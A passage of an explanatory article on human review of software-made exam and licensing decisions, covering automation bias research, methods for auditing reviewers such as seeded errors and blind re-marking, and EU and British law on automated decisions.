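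Pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as students flying alone, and *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the published version of the study, reports the same result for missed events. If two people each miss 31% of events independently, both should miss only about 10%. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it should have detected a drop from 31% to 10%.

The two students in a pair were far from independent. They watched the same screen and used the same aid, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to do. Each could assume that the other was watching. Skitka cites earlier research in which people made more than twice as many errors on a vigilance task in groups of three as they did alone. A second examiner who sits beside the first, or countersigns her decision, could easily have the same problem, whereas one who assesses the candidate separately, without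 knowing the first result, has no one to rely on.

### Accountability

Some ways of holding people accountable for their decisions have helped. But in the simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, imposing accountability on professional pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers looked for this link only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

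In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in an experiment that students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

Holding reviewers accountable may keep a less reliable aid from increasing their mistakes. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more mistakes, but not if they were accountable. Accountability can also slow people down. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, participants who expected to justify their strategy took longer on a task they shared with an AI.

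An examining body should therefore hold examiners responsible for the accuracy of all their results, including those where they agreed with the machine.

Reviewers also need the power to act. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Making Ofqual's external advisory group more accountable would not have helped students because, according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

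### Finding out whether the review works

None of these measures is reliable enough for a body to adopt without checking that it works. Three kinds of check can show whether reviewers are correcting the machine's mistakes.

**Seeded errors**, the planted wrong recommendations described earlier, show what share of mistakes reviewers correct. This catch rate is r in the earlier formulas. The number of seeded errors needed to estimate it is

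n = 1.96² · r · (1 − r) / d²

where d is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a catch rate of about 50% and a margin of ten percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96. A margin of five points takes about 384. A rate of 50% needs the largest sample, so 96 is enough whatever the true rate turns out to be.

At ten minutes a file, examiners need 16 hours to review 96 files with one seeded error each. Spread over 40 examiners, that is two or three files each. The body can use the results to estimate how well the whole team catches errors, but not to rank individuals. Even an examiner who catches 6 of 12 seeded errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from 21% to 79%.

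The seeded errors must also resemble real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught wrong digits far more often than errors that broke the reporting rules, so a body that seeds only obvious mistakes will overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. Real errors from past years are the best source. The body should include problems that the software failed to report. It should also keep the total number of seeded errors low, because people find common targets more easily than rare ones. If software makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 files, adding 96 more nearly doubles how often reviewers meet one.

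**Random blind re-marking** uses real cases instead. The body draws finished files at random and gives each to an examiner who sees neither the machine's result nor the original decision. Of the three checks, only this one estimates how accurate the software is. Measuring an accuracy of 90% to within two points takes about 860 files.

Re-marking files to estimate the catch rate, the share of wrong results that reviewers catch, takes a lot of work because most files contain no mistake. Finding 96 wrong results takes about 960 files if the software is right 90% of the time, and 9,600 if it is right 99% of the time. Re-markers also make mistakes. If they are wrong on 5% of files and the software is wrong on 1%, most of their disagreements with it will be their own errors, so a panel has to settle each one.

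In **an override audit**, the panel judges the cases in which reviewers changed the machine's result. For pass/fail decisions, these are the only cases in which review affected the outcome, so the audit shows whether review did more good than harm. Reviewer A from the earlier example made 48 overrides in 1,000 files, and 30 (62.5%) were right. With only 48 cases, though, the true share could be slightly below half. She would need about 60 overrides, from roughly 1,200 files, before the body could be fairly confident that she was helping.

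Auditing overrides doesn't detect the mistakes reviewers left alone, so a body also needs seeded errors. The panel should also receive some results that reviewers confirmed, without knowing which are which. Otherwise its members will know that every file is an override, which may make them judge it more harshly or more kindly.

### A protocol for a licensing body

Consider a body that records every test, and whose software and examiners each reach the right pass/fail decision 90% of the time.

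1. **The first examiner judges alone.** She watches the whole recording or reads the whole script, then enters a pass or fail and the facts that decided it. She never sees the machine's result, and the system locks her entry.
2. **The computer compares the two results.** If they agree, the result normally stands.
3. **A second examiner judges the doubtful cases.** The triggers are a disagreement, a score within a set distance of the cut score, low confidence from the software, or missing data. He sees neither earlier result, and his decision is final.
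4. **The second examiner also receives a random 5% of the other files.** He can't tell which these are, so he can't assume that every file is disputed. They also serve as blind re-marking, and a panel settles any new disagreement.

How much this helps depends on how often examiners and software make the same mistake. Suppose they are both wrong on 50 files in 1,000, and the second examiner is right on 80% of disagreements. Leaving aside the other triggers:

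| First examiner and machine | Files | Right with the machine alone | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 850 | 850 | 850 |
| Only the machine right | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Only the examiner right | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 930 |

Review raises accuracy from 90% to 93%, which means 30 more correct results in 1,000 cases. It takes 1,000 first assessments, 100 more to settle disagreements and 45 random assessments. At ten minutes each, that is about 190 hours, or more than six hours for each additional correct result. Whether this is worth it depends on how much harm a wrong result does.

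The body should record both examiners' decisions and reasons, how long each spent, which parts of the recording they opened, the machine's result and confidence, the software version, the final result and the outcome of any appeal. From these records and the three checks, it can monitor:

- the machine's accuracy, from the random re-marking;
- the shares of right results kept and wrong results corrected, which are 99% and 40% in the table;
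- the share of overrides that were right;
- how often examiners and machine disagree, since a sudden change may mean that the software, the candidates or the marking has changed.

The assessment body should calculate each rate separately for machine passes and machine fails, and for different groups of candidates where there is enough data. Seeded errors, which here are old files with a wrong machine result attached, test the whole procedure. Examiners don't see the machine's result, so a missed error reflects their own misjudgement rather than deference to the machine.

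Cheating review needs a different first step, because nobody can watch every recording. The examining body can mix unflagged recordings with flagged ones without telling reviewers which are which. Adding one unflagged recording for each flagged one doubles the work, but reviewers can no longer assume a recording is suspicious because it was sent to them, and the body gets some idea of how much cheating the software misses.

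Now suppose the supplier improves the software until it is right 99% of the time, while the examiners stay as accurate as before. In 1,000 files, the machine and the first examiner are both wrong on 5, only the machine is right on 95, and only the examiner is right on another 5. The second examiner, still right on 80% of disagreements, corrects 4 of the machine's mistakes but overturns 19 of its correct results. The review lowers accuracy from 99% to 97.5%, and the body pays for about 190 hours of work per 1,000 candidates.

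An override audit would reveal this. After 10,000 candidates, only about 40 of about 230 overrides (17%) would have been right. If false passes and false fails are equally harmful, the body should stop letting examiners overturn results when the 95% interval for the share of correct overrides is entirely below 50%. If a false pass is four times as harmful as a false fail, as assumed earlier, the threshold is 80% for overturned fails and 20% for overturned passes. The body might then stop examiners from overturning fails but still let them overturn passes.

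Before ending review, the body could allow overrides only for facts that a second person can verify, such as a failed sensor or a child in the road, and audit those overrides separately. If they are also wrong more often than right, routine review should end. The random blind re-marking should continue, because candidates may learn to exploit the software, and without re-marking the body could not tell if the software's accuracy had fallen far enough for examiners to help again.

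## What does the law require of human review?

In the European Union, data protection law restricts significant decisions made without real human involvement. An examining body that ends routine review because its software is more accurate than its examiners could therefore make its results unlawful. The restriction can also apply if the body keeps its examiners but they only confirm what the software decided.

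### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data, so the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to exams. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. Refusing someone a driving licence clearly meets that test, but a low mark on one piece of coursework might not.

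The leading case on Article 22 is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

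The CJEU rejected this last argument. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU held that when a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, people could not get an explanation, since SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. The court did not say how often a bank would have to follow a score before the score counted as a decision.

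Article 22 prohibits such decisions even if nobody complains, with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a poor basis for a licensing authority, because the GDPR requires people to give it freely and a learner can't get a licence anywhere else, so the authority will normally need a law that authorises the decisions. That law must provide safeguards, including sound statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and discrimination. It must also give the candidate the right to ask for a person to intervene, to put her side and to challenge the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as voiceprints used to identify people.

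Under such a law, an authority can let software decide every case and provide human review only on request. This may correct few errors, since most of the Bar-Ilan students who lost marks because of a faulty file never appealed.

### An examiner who nearly always confirms a fail

Suppose software fails 200 of 1,000 learners and passes the other 800. The examiner upholds 198 of the fails but overturns 78 of the passes, so she agrees with the software 92% of the time. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, her 99% agreement with the machine's fails matters more than the overall rate, because the judges looked at what happened to people with inadequate scores. A court could conclude that the software had in effect decided who failed.

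It might not, for two reasons. SCHUFA and the banks were separate organisations, which is how the gap in protection arose. If one authority runs the software and employs the examiner, it can't claim that somebody else knows how the result came about. The comparison is closer when an outside company supplies results to an authority that acts on them. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes how Austria's data protection authority applied the judgment to another credit agency in 2025. The authority barred the agency from scoring the complainant without consent where others would use the score for an automated decision.

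The other reason is that examiners can agree with the software without relying on it. If 99% of its fail decisions are right, an examiner who carefully watches every drive should uphold about 99% of them. An authority that wants to prove its examiners make the decisions themselves therefore needs records of their independent judgments, or at least evidence that they catch errors deliberately added to the software's results.

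### What counted as real human involvement in Austria

An Austrian case tested the same reasoning inside a single organisation. The public employment service had developed an algorithm, AMAS, that sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium or low chances of finding work. Its advisers used the result but made the final decision about what help to offer. The data protection authority banned the system in 2020, but a court lifted the ban because the advisers, not the algorithm, made the decisions.

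Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that ruling two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. The employment service had instructed its advisers not to accept the algorithm's result without question (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025, *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*). The court held that this instruction did not by itself rule out that the result was decisive, and sent the case back to the lower court.

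In September 2025 the lower court again found in favour of the employment service. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), it held that the advisers had full authority to override the algorithm using additional information. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* gives the details that persuaded it:

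- An adviser always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing their chances.
- Training covered things the algorithm left out, such as motivation, debts and housing problems.
- Advisers could see why the algorithm had put someone in a group and ask a colleague to check whether the result was plausible.
- They were allowed, and sometimes obliged, to depart from the result, and the software could not then overwrite their correction.
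- Offices monitored these corrections so that they could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the algorithm's results.
- Jobseekers could complain to an ombudsman.

The interview is probably the most valuable of these, because it gave advisers information of their own. But the court seems too confident about the rest. The data protection authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations without using their discretion. The court saw "no indications" of this, given the service's guidelines and controls. Guidelines and training are weak evidence of what people do. Skitka and colleagues warned students about automation bias, and the students still followed many wrong instructions. The employment service had been piloting the algorithm since 2018, so a sample of cases with known errors could have shown how often its advisers corrected them.

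Formal authority to override an algorithm can mean little in practice. The EDPS reports that advisers in Poland could also override a similar system, which sorted jobseekers, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation should then treat the system as if it were deciding alone. The EDPS also recommends outside audits of how often reviewers follow the system. Its example is a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed the tool's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS report expressly avoids legal interpretation, so the presumption is advice to organisations and does not bind a court.

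Candidates may also struggle to find out how software assessed them. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) ruled that a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up had this right only if the score had been decisive in an actual decision about him. A candidate who has failed can point to an actual decision, but one whom cheating-detection software flagged and a reviewer cleared may have no right to learn how the software produced the flag.

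Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including a change to Article 22. A draft compromise between member states dropped that change, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a digital rights campaign group. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reports that the Commission's proposals were still before the Council and the European Parliament in July 2026.

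### The AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to solely automated decisions. *When is a decision automated* argues that this category does not fit many real systems, which assist human decision-makers without replacing them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers such systems if they are "high-risk", and its Article 14 sets out the requirements for human oversight.

Suppliers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may over-rely on it, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

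Awareness is a modest requirement, since people who know about automation bias can still show it. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or require anyone to test them with seeded errors. It requires two people to verify a result separately before anyone acts on it, but only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, and with some exceptions.

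Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Its entries on education include AI that evaluates learning outcomes and AI that monitors and detects prohibited behaviour by students during tests. Software that marks school or university exams or monitors students for cheating will therefore usually be high-risk.

Marking software that only provides a check score may not count as high-risk. Under Article 6, a system on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only looks for departures from earlier decision patterns and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. One example in the Act's preamble is software that checks whether a teacher has departed from her usual grading pattern. The GRE check score looks somewhat similar, since an examiner marks first and the engine only triggers a second reading. But the exemption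 never applies to software that profiles people, and a court might decide that scoring a candidate's writing ability is profiling.

No entry in Annex III mentions driving tests. The closest is the one on learning outcomes, but the education entries describe educational and vocational training institutions, and a licensing authority is not obviously one of these. The entry more plausibly covers a lorry driver's test at the end of a vocational course. Another entry covers access to essential public benefits and services, but an ordinary driving licence does not fit that well either. Part of a sensor-based test may not be AI under the Act, which excludes software that only applies rules written by people, such as "fail any car that touches this line". An ordinary driving test therefore probably falls outside the high-risk rules, though Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply. Bar exams run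 by a professional regulator raise the same doubt, because their candidates may not be students of any institution.

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* lists that law as in force since 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

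### The British test

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a more permissive rule. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, although ministers can make regulations about particular kinds of case.

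In Britain, an organisation can generally let software make significant decisions about people, with stricter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. It must tell people about these decisions and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British examining body could therefore usually end routine human review without a special law permitting it, which an EU body would need, but it would owe candidates these safeguards.

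The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, wrote its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023) before the Act. It says reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation against all the available information and have the authority and competence to reject it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. Whether reviewers can demonstrate genuine assessment is a better test than how often they agree with the system, because an examining body can provide evidence of this, such as logs showing that examiners watched the video before deciding.

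Ofqual, England's exam regulator, is stricter about marking. In *Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence in the qualifications sector* (2024), it stated that using AI as the sole marker of students' work does not comply with its rules. So an awarding body can't replace its examiners with software, even if it offers appeals and the software is more accurate. The ban is less clear about how much a human marker may rely on a mark suggested by AI. A marker who copies every suggested mark defeats the purpose of the ban, but the awarding body could still say that a person marked each script.

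### Can people do what these laws expect?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Green objects that the policies assume reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Evidence from experiments and from practice suggests that they often can't, so requiring their involvement doesn't reliably prevent harm.

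Green also argues that oversight rules can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that might hesitate to let a poor algorithm decide alone can adopt it by promising that an official will check the results, and can then blame the official if something goes wrong. He proposes that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their staff can oversee it as planned. The public should then be able to review this justification before the agency adopts the system.

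The EDPS shares both concerns. It warns against using oversight to justify a defective system and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. The suppliers assumed that doctors would catch its errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it. The report also describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which employees were supposed to review automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits. Many staff processed them without proper review, partly because managers set targets for how many to issue.

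The main reply is that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists others, including explaining a decision, treating the people affected with dignity, and making somebody accountable. A student accused of cheating can dispute a reviewer's statement that he was reading from a phone, but he can do little to dispute a suspicion score of 74. If a named official has to make the accusation, a tribunal can question her about it. People accused in the TOEIC affair needed that kind of hearing to challenge a voice match.

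This is a good argument for reasons, responsibility and appeals, but a weaker one for having an examiner confirm every result. If she accepts a machine's fail without looking at the drive and then writes a justification, her reasons don't explain the decision. Holding her responsible is also unfair if she had two minutes per file and no way to check the sensors. An authority could provide all three without routine confirmation. It could publish the rules for failing, give each failed candidate the video of their faults, name an official who answers for the system's error rate, and let candidates appeal to a panel that can change the result.

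Green's objection is strongest when a body relies on its reviewers to prevent wrong results. To meet his demand for evidence, the body would then have to show how many of the software's errors its reviewers catch. None of the EU or British rules described here expressly requires that figure.
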